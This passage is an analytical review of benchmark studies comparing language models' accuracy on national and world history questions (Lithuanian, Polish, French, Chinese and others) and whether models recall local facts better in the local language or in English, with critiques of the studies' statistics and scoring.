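Kostiuk and colleagues put the languages into three groups: Nordic (Danish, Finnish and Swedish), Baltic (Lithuanian, Latvian and Estonian), and a mixed group of English, Ukrainian and Arabic. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the three largest models and one small one. Some of the averages are up to one percentage point too low, apparently because Kostiuk and colleagues cut off decimals instead of rounding.

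| Model | Nordic, national | Nordic, general | Baltic, national | Baltic, general | Mixed, national | Mixed, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 89 | 88 | 89 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72b | 74 | 87 | 71 | 83 | 76 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 72 | 82 | 72 | 81 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7b | 49 | 62 | 46 | 48 | 58 | 73 |

GPT-4o was far ahead on national history. Its merged score in Lithuanian was 92%, while the best model in *EXAMS* scored 41% in 2020 on the Lithuanian questions, which also covered geology. Some of that rise may come from GPT-4o having memorized the questions, which had been public with their answers for four years before its release.

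The three large models show no common pattern across the language groups on national history. GPT-4o did best in the Baltic group and worst in the mixed one, as the hypothesis predicts. Qwen2.5 72b did the reverse, and Llama 3.1 70b scored the same in all three. None of these models' scores varied by more than 5 points between groups, and Kostiuk and colleagues report no test of whether such differences could be due to chance. The 12-point gap between the mixed and Baltic groups for Qwen2.5 7b is much harder to attribute to chance.

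GPT-4o's result seems to support the hypothesis less when the mixed group is split up. The model scored 90% in English, 86% in Ukrainian and 79% in Arabic. Without Arabic, the group's average is 88%, the same as the Baltic group's and one point above the Nordic group's. The apparent advantage of Lithuania's neighbours therefore comes only from the low score in Arabic. Arabic was also GPT-4o's worst language on general history, so the low score does not seem to be specific to questions about Lithuania.

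The Baltic average has a different flaw as a test of shared context, because a third of it is the Lithuanian score. Only the Latvian and Estonian scores can show whether neighbours' languages help. Those languages did not help Qwen2.5 72b, which scored 72% on national history in Latvian and 70% in Estonian, compared with 74% in Lithuanian and 73% in Arabic.

### Models trained on Nordic text

If Nordic text contains more about Lithuania than other text, a model trained on more of it should score higher. The Nordic-trained models make it possible to check this.

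One of the models came from AI Sweden, Sweden's national centre for applied AI. According to AI Sweden's *Models & Resources*, the developers further trained Meta's Llama 3 8b on the Nordic Pile, a large collection of text mostly in Nordic languages and English. The resulting model scored 43% on national history in Swedish and 42% in Danish. Kostiuk and colleagues compare it with Llama 3.1 8b, which scored 49% and 48% in the same two languages, and Qwen2.5 7b, which scored 52% and 51%.

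The Nordic version is best compared with the ordinary Llama 3 8b, since the two share a starting point. The ordinary model scored 47% in Swedish and 46% in Danish, 4 points above the Nordic version in both. On general history, the two tied in Swedish, and the Nordic version was 4 points behind in Danish. These scores give no sign that Nordic training helped. They also don't show that it did harm, because differences of this size could be chance, the two versions were trained differently to follow instructions, and Kostiuk and colleagues ran them with different software.

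GPT-4o scored twice as high as the model on Lithuanian history in Swedish, although the model was not weak in Swedish. AI Sweden describes the version trained to follow instructions as on a par with ChatGPT 4, citing its high place in a ranking of models for Swedish.

The other four Nordic-trained models belong to the GPT-SW3 family. From smallest to largest, they scored 27%, 27%, 23% and 32% on the national history questions in Swedish; guessing would score 25%. Only the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored clearly above chance, and only in Swedish and Danish. It scored 24% in English.

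These scores are weak evidence about shared context, because the models were poor at exam questions in general. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, tested the family on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions in English. Without solved examples, the 6.7b model scored 29% and the smallest 20%. If a model barely beats guessing on school science, its history scores are unlikely to show whether it learned about the Grand Duchy from Swedish text. The versions with 20 and 40 billion parameters did somewhat better on the science questions, but Kostiuk and colleagues did not test them.

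The training text also supports this. After weighting, it was 35% Swedish, 23% English, 17% Norwegian and 15% Danish, with the remainder Icelandic and computer code. Ekgren and colleagues list no Baltic language in the mix, so anything the models learned about Lithuania had to come from mentions in Scandinavian and English text.

Nordic text does teach a model other things. In *SAGA* (2026), a study of training methods for Nordic languages, a grammar-analysis program could parse 87.3% of the Danish from GPT-SW3 1.3b, against 76.8% for Phi-4, a multilingual model more than ten times its size. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares models trained on text that Norwegians wrote with models trained on text translated from English. Throughout training, the models given native text did better on a Norwegian quiz and on Norwegian idioms. Native text seems to teach a model the language and culture of the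 people who wrote it, and a Norwegian newspaper archive is mostly about Norway, not Lithuania.

That suggests training a model on more Lithuanian text instead, which Kostiuk and colleagues recommend for the Baltic languages generally. None of their models had such training, so they could not measure its effect. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) offers encouraging evidence. It reports that open models with extra training in Estonian improved significantly on every Estonian ability tested, including factual knowledge.

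### Where the text and the tables disagree

Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that shared cultural or historical context alone does not guarantee better performance, which fits their scores. They also write that the failure of the Nordic-trained models to beat the multilingual ones rejects their initial hypothesis. That is a lot to conclude from five models, four of which could hardly answer exam questions at all.

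Several of their descriptions of the scores are wrong. GPT-4o did better on general history than on national history in all three language groups and in every language except Latvian, although they write that it was the only model that didn't. Its gaps were only 1 to 5 points, so the gap in any one language could be chance. Llama 3.2 3b, the smallest multilingual model, did no better on general history than on national history in the Baltic languages, where its scores of 33% and 34% were not far above guessing.

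Three of the smaller models, Llama 3 8b, Llama 3.1 8b and Qwen2.5 7b, did best on national history when asked in English. Qwen2.5 7b got 64% in English but 47% in Lithuanian, which was also below its scores in Arabic (53%) and Ukrainian (57%). Kostiuk and colleagues nevertheless write that these three models are better aligned with Lithuanian history when asked in a Nordic language or in Lithuanian.

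The table probably also contains a misprint. It gives the largest GPT-SW3 model, tested in Danish, 33% on national history, 29% on general history and 29% on both together. The two halves are nearly equal in size, so the combined score should be about 31%.

The error that matters most for the hypothesis is the introduction's claim that performance was best in the Nordic group. On national history, the mixed group equalled or beat the Nordic group for all seven open multilingual models, and it beat the Baltic group for six and tied for the seventh. GPT-4o is the only exception. A reader who relied on the text would conclude that Nordic languages gave models some special access to Lithuanian history, which the scores do not support.

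English accounts for most of the mixed group's lead. Without it, Ukrainian and Arabic average within 3 points of the Nordic group for six of the seven open models, and are 5 points ahead for Qwen2.5 7b. These two languages from outside the region therefore did about as well as three from within it, even after two rounds of translation. But the comparison is imperfect because much of Ukraine once belonged to the Grand Duchy, and Ukraine arguably shares more history with Lithuania than Denmark does.

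## Do models know less about a nation's own history than about world history?

Almost every multilingual model that Kostiuk and colleagues tested did worse on Lithuanian history than on general history, by roughly 10 points for the large open models and 1 to 5 for GPT-4o. Researchers have since found a similar gap in Poland, using newer models and questions that mostly have no answer options. Models also do worse on facts that appear mainly in local sources. But examiners may write harder questions about their own country, which could also explain the Lithuanian and Polish gaps, and hardly anyone has checked whether they do.

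### The Polish school-leaving exam

Trzoss and colleagues gave eight models the 2023, 2024 and 2025 history papers from the Matura, the exam Polish pupils sit at the end of secondary school. The papers contain 112 short-answer questions, split about equally between Polish and world history, and each paper also requires an essay of at least 600 words. The short questions come with sources, such as a chronicle, a map or a propaganda poster, and pupils often have to make and justify a decision about the source.

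The test covered eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They received the questions and images in Polish, without solved examples, and answered every question three times. The marking followed the exam board's official scheme, and an experienced examiner trained by the board checked the marks. Because the whole exam is in Polish, weak Polish should lower a model's scores on both Polish and world history, so it is unlikely to explain a gap between them.

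Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.6%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.2%. The pupils' average was 44.1%, and even GPT-4o, the weakest model, ranked at the 94th percentile of pupils or higher every year. The essays raise the weaker models' scores, though, because most models got nearly full marks for them. A pupil writes one essay, worth 15 of the 60 marks, while each model wrote on all three set topics, for 45 of 90 marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 89% overall, which implies only about 79% on the short answers.

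High essay marks are also weak evidence of historical judgement. Some topics contained a thesis that a good candidate should reject or accept only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with the thesis in two-thirds of its essays on such topics, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one-ninth. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side. Trzoss and colleagues used only the short answers to compare Polish and world history.

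On the short answers, the top two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, for example, got 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history, so it lost more than three times as many marks on the Polish questions.

Trzoss and colleagues had predicted lower scores on Polish history, and they suggest that nationally specific content especially disadvantages weaker models. The scores fit that interpretation, but they rest on few questions. With about 56 questions of each kind, Grok 4's gap is equivalent to about three questions. The margin of error is roughly 8 points for Grok 4's gap and well over 10 for the gap of a model that gets only four-fifths of the marks. Even the largest gap could therefore depend on which questions happened to come up in these three years. The agreement between six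 models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same questions, and a few awkward ones about Poland would lower all their scores.

The lack of a gap for the top two models is just as hard to interpret, since a score of 96% leaves little room for one. The exam may be too easy to reveal any difference in the stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

The period a question covers may also explain part of the gap. Questions on antiquity are nearly all world history, because Poland did not yet exist, and questions on the Polish People's Republic, the communist state that lasted until 1989, are all Polish history. The models scored close to full marks on antiquity, and their scores varied most on the twentieth century and the communist period. They may therefore be weaker on recent history in general rather than on Poland in particular. Testing this would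 require comparing Polish and world questions from the same century, but Trzoss and colleagues report the scores by place and by period separately.

### Two mistakes that more facts might not fix

Trzoss and colleagues also read the answers that earned no marks and found two recurring mistakes, which may have little to do with how much a model knows about Poland.

One type of error, called source decontextualisation, occurs when a model reasons from the contents of a source without considering who wrote it, when and why. In a question from 2024, the models had to identify which of two fragments of a chronicle describes the later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong on all three attempts because they compared the contents of the fragments and ignored the context in which the chronicler wrote. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly. A model that makes this error would presumably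 also make it with a French or Chinese chronicle.

The other is temporal disorientation, in which a model identifies the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order. In 2025, pupils had to decide whether one source described the fate of a military formation created by a treaty in another source. The models often recognised what the sources were about but misplaced the events in time, and they earned 42% of the marks on average. The pattern was especially strong in questions on communist Poland. Limited knowledge of Polish chronology could explain this mistake, since a model trained on little text about Poland in the 1940s will struggle to put the events in order.

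Trzoss and colleagues conclude that on the hardest questions the models lack historical reasoning rather than facts. That seems right for the chronicle question but is less clear for the communist period, where a model can give the same wrong answer either because it doesn't know a date or because it reasons poorly about dates.

### Well-documented facts and local ones

*INCLUDE-2.0* covers far more countries than the Polish study, but history makes up just under a tenth of its questions. About 78% of the questions had not appeared in earlier public datasets. Romanou and colleagues compared their four question types but did not compare a country's own history with world history.

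The researchers tested four commercial models and 19 open ones. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the commercial models and two of the better open ones on questions in the original languages. The averages weight each language equally.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
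| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B (open) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B (open) | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 |

On average, the four commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions, whose answers are mainly in local sources, than on region-anchored questions, whose answers are in English reference works. The open models scored 14.4 points lower on average, and a few of them dropped by more than 20. The gap also appears when the questions are in English, so weak command of the local language cannot be the only cause.

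All six models in the table did better on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, which come mostly from subjects such as mathematics and science. Being about a particular country therefore does not by itself make a question hard for a model. The difficulty seems to depend on whether people outside the country have written about the answer. If this holds for history, a famous national event such as the partitions of Poland should be about as easy for a model as the French Revolution. The gap on a national exam should then depend on how many of its questions concern obscure people and local events.

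The direction of the drop is more certain than its size. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and it may have put facts that models often get wrong into the region-embedded group. That group also includes folk instruments, regional dishes and local rituals, so the drop for history alone could be larger or smaller. People might also find these questions harder, but Romanou and colleagues have no human scores for comparison.

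### Questions that models miss in both languages

Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models seem to lack. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if the 23 models as a group do no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. They found that 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions combined are knowledge-dark. Among countries with thousands of such questions, the share is highest in Ghana, at 34.2% of 5,708 questions, and Nigeria, at 30.0% of 8,406. In Ethiopia it is 25.3% of 2,013. The share is also above 30% in Qatar, Israel and Hungary, but these countries have only 94 to 259 questions each.

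Missing knowledge plausibly explains much of this, given how little text exists in many of the languages. But a fact can count as dark even if the best models get it right. Only four of the 23 models are commercial, and if those four answer correctly while all the others fail, the group scores 17%, below the chance level of 25%.

Errors in the English versions may also explain some wrong answers. GPT-5.5 translated the questions from languages such as Ga and Dangme, both spoken in Ghana, where even the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 46%. If GPT-5.5 misread a question in Ga, its English version may be wrong, and a model could fail in both languages even though it knows the fact.

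Scores below chance need a separate explanation. If nearly all the models miss a question, something is leading them to the same wrong option, perhaps a common misconception, a mistranslation or an error in the answer key. Questions with scores significantly below chance make up about half of Ghana's dark share and 32.8 of the 37.5 percentage points in Qatar's. It would therefore be sensible to check the Qatar answer key before concluding that models know little about the country.

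The ranking of countries is also uncertain because the exams differ in subject and difficulty. An exam with many specialist questions would produce a high dark share in any country.

### World regions and single countries

An earlier test used questions in the same form for the whole world, which avoids some of the differences between national exams. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from Seshat, a databank on past societies that historians and research assistants have compiled. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, the researchers wanted to know whether chatbots could help historians and archaeologists gather data.

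The test uses about 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, mostly from 4000 BCE to 1850 CE. Each question names a society, a period and a feature, such as writing, and the model must classify the feature as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. "Inferred" means that there is little direct evidence, but indirect evidence suggests the answer. The model sees four solved examples and reasons before it answers.

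The right answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, so a model that always chose it would score 47% without knowing anything. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the four kinds of answer:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on "present" + accuracy on "absent" + accuracy on "inferred present" + accuracy on "inferred absent")/4.

A model that always answers "present" gets 100% on the questions where that is correct and 0% on the other three kinds, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, the same as for guessing. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an online record of the results, Llama 3.1 70B has the highest plain accuracy, at 53.2%, but GPT-4-Turbo has the highest balanced accuracy, at 46.0% compared with 40.8% for Llama.

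GPT-4-Turbo did best on Latin America (49%) and worst on Oceania (38%). It got 44% on Europe and 43% on sub-Saharan Africa, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B also did better on Latin America than on Europe. Europe should have come near the top if models simply knew most about the places historians have written most about.

Some of the surprise comes from how Hauser and colleagues drew the regions. The European societies come from Iceland, the Paris Basin, Latium, Crete and the Lena River Valley in Siberia. Models also did better on early periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55% on 8000 to 6000 BCE, but 39% on 1500 to 2000 CE. The early questions may be easier to answer by reasoning, since a Neolithic village, for example, is unlikely to have had professional judges. Models could then score higher on a region with more early societies in the databank, even without more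 knowledge of its history.

These results cover regions rather than nations, and most of the societies existed before modern states. Chartier, Dakkoune and colleagues (2024) tested models on one modern nation, France. In *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage (LLM)*, they put historical questions in French, of varying type, theme and difficulty, to ten models, and the answers had numerous shortcomings. The work is part of a project on the historical atlas of Nouvelle-Aquitaine, a region in south-western France, according to their slides. Trzoss and colleagues cite the 2025 follow-up, *HiBenchLLM*, as confirming that models do worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including French history. France is a large country with an enormous historical literature, so if the finding is right, the problem is not confined to small nations.

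The newest of these tests, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers one country's history in more depth. Historians wrote 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years, and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. Some questions only require an explanation of a term, while others call for an argument from evidence or an essay in the style of a Qing dynasty candidate. Gao and colleagues report that the 18 models they tested had significant deficiencies in all-round historical research skills. But the historians discarded questions that were too easy, and the test has no matching questions on other countries, so the results cannot show that models know Chinese history less well than world history.

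Some other history scores do not allow a fair comparison between national and world history. Turatali and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on KyrgyzMMLU, and all of them scored higher on Kyrgyz history than on their average across subjects. Without solved examples, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 81% on history and 53% on mathematics. National history is therefore not always a model's weakest subject, but the test has no world-history questions. On *TUMLU*, a set of school questions in Turkic languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on history in Turkish and 71% in Azerbaijani (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025). Isbarov and colleagues warn that the difficulty differs between languages, and they do not separate national from world history.

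### Are the national questions harder?

Examiners may set more detailed questions about their own country's history because pupils spend more time on it. A Polish exam, for example, may require pupils to name a minor Polish minister but only the most famous French one. If so, a model could know the two countries' histories equally well and still lose more marks on the Polish questions.

People's results on the same questions would help to test this objection, but few of the studies have them.

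| Study | What it compares | Check on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trzoss and colleagues | Polish and world history | Pupils' average for each paper and their hardest questions, but no separate averages for Polish and world history |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Lithuanian and general history | None |
| Romanou and colleagues | Four question types | None |
| Hauser and colleagues | World regions | No human scores, but the same questions recur for many societies |
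| *HiBenchLLM* | French and other history | No human scores |
| Gao and colleagues | Chinese examination history only | Historians' labels of "general" or "hard" |

The Korean exams in *KMMLU* also have results from real candidates, but those results cannot show whether Korean history is harder than world history.

The Polish study comes closest to testing this properly. Trzoss and colleagues use the exam board's reports to list six questions that pupils found especially hard. At least three are about other countries: German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, the French kings who reigned during certain events, and the meaning of "Paris is worth a mass". A fourth is about two republican offices, probably Roman ones. The other two, on a battle and a ruler, may or may not be about Poland. The models, by contrast, did worst mainly on questions about chronology or twentieth-century Poland.

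This is some evidence against the objection, because if the Polish questions were simply harder, more of them should be among the questions pupils did worst on. But six questions is a very small sample, and pupils are not a neutral standard. They have spent years learning Polish history and hear about it outside school, so a question on French kings may be hard for them only because they know less about France. The same question can be easy for a model trained on a lot of English text about France.

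Pupils' averages for Polish and world history would make it possible to estimate how much of a model's gap between the two comes from question difficulty. One common approach uses the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), and assumes that a harder set of questions divides everyone's odds by the same number. Grok 4's odds were 0.976/0.024, or about 41, on world history, and 0.917/0.083, or about 11, on Polish history. For difficulty alone to explain this gap, the Polish questions would have to divide the odds by about 3.7. Pupils who average 44% would then score roughly 60% on world history and 29% on Polish history.

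If the pupils' actual scores were much closer together than that, difficulty could explain only part of Grok 4's gap. If pupils did better on Polish history, the model's relative weakness would be larger than its 5.9-point gap, though some of that would come from what pupils are taught. The estimate is rough, because the questions vary within each group and Grok 4 lost few marks in either. But the calculation would take little work. The exam board presumably has the results for every question, since its reports identify the hardest ones.

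Hauser and colleagues' data allow a different kind of control, because their questions cover the same features for every society. A researcher could compare a model's answers about writing in Latium and in Hawaii, for example. This would hold the wording and level of detail constant, although the evidence for some societies is thinner. The comparison is possible because Stanford AIMS Lab has released the models' answers to individual questions. The models' error rates would not work as a measure of difficulty, since a question that most models miss may be easy for anyone who has read the relevant book.

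If, as the objection holds, examiners everywhere set harder questions on their own country, models should also do worse on American history in American exams. Hauser and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored above 80% in Advanced Placement US History, an exam that American pupils take for university credit, but above 60% in the World History exam. These figures appear to be percentiles among human candidates, which is how OpenAI reported GPT-4's exam results. If so, they partly adjust for the difference in difficulty, although different pupils sit the two exams. Older models scored about equally on US, European and world history in *MMLU*, a widely used set of English multiple-choice questions.

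On American exams, therefore, models do no worse on national history than on world history, and GPT-4 did better. That is hard to explain if lower scores on national history come only from examiners' habits. It fits better with the pattern in *INCLUDE-2.0*, because historians have documented the American past in English more thoroughly than almost any other.

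## Is a nation's history easier to recall in its own language or in English?

In the Lithuanian study, GPT-4o scored 91% on national history in Lithuanian and 90% in English, while the small model Qwen2.5 7b scored 47% in Lithuanian and 64% in English. Researchers have since compared raw scores for dozens of languages, and their results disagree too. Models usually score higher in English if they are weak or the questions were first written in English, and higher in the country's own language if they are strong and the questions were first written in that language. Few of these studies deal with history alone, so much of the evidence comes from questions about monuments, singers, food and manners.

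### Questions that began in English

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, introduce XNationQA, a test with 49,280 multiple-choice questions in seven languages about nine countries. They took 1,760 entries from English Wikipedia's lists of wars, leaders, national parks and UNESCO heritage sites. They wrote a question about each entry in four English wordings, then machine-translated them all into the other six languages.

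The history questions ask when a war began or when a leader was born. One example from Tanwar and colleagues is "What year did Navarrese Civil War start according to Spanish history?" The options are 1436, 1439, 1451 (the correct answer) and 1460. The wrong years are so close to the right one that knowing the rough period is little help.

The table gives percent accuracy for three of the better models, all now old. The figures combine the questions on all nine countries.

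| Model and topic | English | German | Spanish | Russian | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, wars | 74 | 69 | 69 | 68 | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-4, leaders | 62 | 62 | 63 | 56 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B, wars | 72 | 64 | 59 | 54 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B, leaders | 80 | 83 | 80 | 63 | 58 | 36 | 29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, wars | 77 | 74 | 71 | 66 | 26 | 49 | 48 |
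| Mixtral 8x7B, leaders | 89 | 85 | 86 | 79 | 9 | 33 | 28 |

All three models score highest in English on wars, and their English scores on leaders are within 3 points of their best in any language. When Tanwar and colleagues looked at each country separately, they often found that a model scored higher in English than in the country's own language.

Some of the lowest scores can't reflect what the models know. In Hindi, Mixtral got 9% on leaders, where blind guessing would get 25%. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 64% on leaders in English but 12% in Chinese, a language it handles well. The scoring program compared each reply with the correct option and probably marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. GPT-4's scores on leaders are also odd, since it is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B but scored 18 points lower in English.

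A higher country score may also reflect an easier list of wars rather than better knowledge of that country's history. Averaged over the seven languages, GPT-4 scored 94% on China's wars and 59% on Spain's. The percentages imply that the test has only eleven Chinese wars and roughly 250 Spanish ones, so the Spanish list must include many obscure wars, while the Chinese list will contain mostly famous ones.

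### How much knowledge carries over

A model can score 60% in two languages and still get different questions right in each. Tanwar and colleagues therefore devised two measures of how well knowledge transfers between languages. For the first, they count a fact as covered in a language if the model answers at least three of the four wordings correctly. Then

total coverage = facts covered in every language / facts covered in at least one language.

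The second measure, smooth coverage, gives credit for partial knowledge. For each fact, it divides the share of wordings the model gets right in its worst language by the share in its best, then averages these ratios over all facts. A model that gets two of the four wordings right in Hindi and all four in English, with the other languages in between, scores 0.5 for that fact.

GPT-4's total coverage was 47% for wars and 28% for leaders, and its smooth coverage was 40% and 24%. Llama 3 8B's total coverage was 21% and 10%, and Mixtral's was 9% and 2%. Transfer was much better among English, German, Spanish and Russian, where GPT-4's total coverage was 71% for wars and 51% for leaders.

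Guessing makes GPT-4's transfer between languages look worse in these figures than it was. To save money, Tanwar and colleagues gave GPT-4 only one wording of each question, so one lucky guess in any language counts as covering the fact. Someone guessing blindly in seven languages would be right at least once on 87% of the facts, but almost never in all seven. If a model knew exactly the same facts in every language, guessed the rest, and had GPT-4's average accuracy, its total coverage would be only about 57% for wars and 44% for leaders. GPT-4 fell 10 to 16 points short of those levels, so its transfer was imperfect, but comparing it with 100% would overstate the shortfall as 53 to 72 points.

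The design of XNationQA also favours English. Every fact comes from a list on English Wikipedia, so nearly all of them are region-anchored. GPT-4 translated the names of the wars and leaders. Language experts rated a sample of the translations at 4.55 out of 5 on average, but they judged grammar, fluency and coherence, so a highly rated question could still use a name for a war that no Hindi textbook uses.

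### Questions that began in the local language

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) took passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages and asked native speakers to discard topics known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language with short answers, such as a name or a number. Professional translators put the non-English questions into English, and the English ones into the other 30 languages.

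This allows a direct comparison, which Hupkes and Bogoychev call the mother tongue effect:

mother tongue effect = score in the original language − score on the same questions in English.

A positive effect means that the model does better in the language of the people who wrote the questions. The effect, averaged over the models, was positive for most languages. For the three best models, it averaged 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. These are large differences on a test where the best average score was 34%. Some weaker models did better in English, and the effect for one version of Mixtral was −5.4.

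Results varied widely around these averages. Gemini's effect ranged from −10 points in one language to +16 in another. Of the questions it got right in the original language or English, it got only 46% right in both. Together with its average scores, this implies that out of 100 questions, it answered roughly 20 correctly in both languages, 14 only in the original and 8 only in English. So even a model that does better in the local language overall can miss many local facts unless it is asked in English.

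Formatting may account for part of the effect. Hupkes and Bogoychev counted an answer as right only if, after some clean-up, it exactly matched an accepted answer, and they note that chat models strayed from the required format especially often in English. In the most extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed an apparent effect of 24 points because the scoring program could hardly read any of its English answers, and they excluded the model. But formatting can't explain the whole effect, because the version of Llama with the largest effect was a base model (one without chat training), and base models followed the format well.

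Hupkes and Bogoychev's other measure, the locality effect, is the difference between a model's scores on local and translated questions in the same language, such as questions that Bengali speakers wrote and questions translated into Bengali from English. They define its sign inconsistently, but its size is clear. It averages less than 1 point for each of the three best models, but in single languages it reached 21 points in one direction and 15 in the other for Gemini. A test translated from English can therefore badly misjudge a model in a particular language even if it is about right on average.

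Newer results on exam questions also favour the original language, though only for strong models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues compared scores on the original questions with scores on English translations by GPT-5.5. The four commercial models scored 3.3 to 8.5 points higher in the original languages, while 18 of the 19 open models scored higher in English. The exception was Gemma 4-31B, the best open model.

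Poor translation into English could explain why the commercial models did better in the original language. Three of the four also did better in the original language on region-agnostic questions, where it should not help, which is some evidence of poor translation. The models may also have memorised some of the original papers.

The advantage, however, varies with the type of question. For GPT-5.5 it was 2.7 points on region-agnostic questions, 3.6 on region-anchored ones and 9.1 on region-embedded ones. If it came only from bad translations that left the model guessing, about 5% of the first group, 6% of the second and 19% of the third would have to be badly translated. Region-embedded questions mention folk instruments and local heroes, which are hard to translate, but region-anchored questions are also full of place names and personal names. Part of the advantage on region-embedded questions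 therefore seems likely to come from recall.

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) offers further evidence that translation isn't the only cause. In that study, GPT-4o translated questions into English before the models answered them. This helped most models on general questions, so the translations were evidently good enough for those, but the models generally did better in the original language on questions specific to that language.

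### Everyday questions and the neurons behind them

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, varied both the language and the country. Their questions were about everyday life and had a version for each country, such as which sports team is most popular or at what age children start preschool. They asked eight models about China and the United States, each in both Chinese and English, and did the same for Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran and West Java.

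On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on Chinese questions in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on Indonesian questions in Indonesian. On Iranian questions, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English. Ying and colleagues attribute the lower Persian score to models such as Bloomz-7b, which was trained on little or no Persian text. On American questions, the models did best in English.

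Ying and colleagues call this pattern "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy". It is striking because the small models they checked did worse in Chinese than in English on general tests. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, scored 71% in English and 61% in Chinese on a translated test of school and university subjects.

But in this design, every question was first written in the country's own language. The questions about China began in Chinese and those about the United States in English, so a small loss from every translation would create the same pattern. The answers also had to match a list, and a list of Indonesian snacks translated into English may lack the English name that a model uses.

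To look for a mechanism, Ying and colleagues examined neurons, the small units inside a model whose activity rises and falls as it processes text. They did this for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. While a model answered a question, they recorded the most active neurons in each layer and called these its key neurons. They then asked the same question in English and calculated

specialised share = key neurons active in Chinese but not in English / all key neurons active in Chinese.

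Ying and colleagues compared this share for questions about China and questions about the United States. Where a model did better in the local language, the share was generally higher for local questions than for American ones, as with Llama 3 in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean. Where it did not do better, as with Sundanese in West Java, the share was lower. Spanish was an exception, which they attribute to its similarity to English. They suggest that the specialised neurons give the model access to knowledge it may not fully reach in English.

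This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is a correlation across a handful of languages in two small models. A neuron may be active because it helps to write Chinese words for Chinese dishes rather than because it stores facts about them. Switching neurons off is a stronger test. Ying and colleagues did this for American questions in English, to decide how many neurons to count as key. Scores on those questions fell, while scores on a science test hardly changed. The missing experiment is to switch off only the specialised Chinese neurons and see whether the model loses the ability to answer questions about China but can still answer other questions in Chinese.

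### Customs and advice

Other studies test whether the best language depends on the subject. In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) had models reason step by step in different languages about cultural and social norms. Some models did better in certain languages other than English, occasionally even in low-resource ones. Choosing a suitable language for the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 10% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to 66%. Agarwal and colleagues suppose that some knowledge exists only in particular "expert" languages because text about a culture is more plentiful in its own language. The result is consistent with this explanation, but also with models having the knowledge in every language and retrieving it more easily in some.

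The best language also varies from model to model. *MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested models on 13 cultures in 13 languages, with questions such as whether giving a clock as a birthday present respects Chinese tradition. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 did best in Chinese on questions about Chinese culture, while Llama 3.3 70B did best in English on most cultures.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a question can change the answer even when the question mentions no country. They gave five open models 20 requests for advice in six languages and translated the replies into English. Another model, used as a judge, could usually identify the culture associated with the request's language from the content of the replies.

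Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 questions about 29 regions and tested Qwen3-14B on them. Its accuracy differed between languages by far more than chance would explain, while adding random text to the questions made no such difference. This shows that language matters for that model, but not that a country's own language is best. Some of the variation may also come from translation, since the questions were originally in English.

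### Why the results differ

| Study | Origin of the questions | Answer format | Language with the higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanwar and colleagues | Lists on English Wikipedia | Four options | Usually English |
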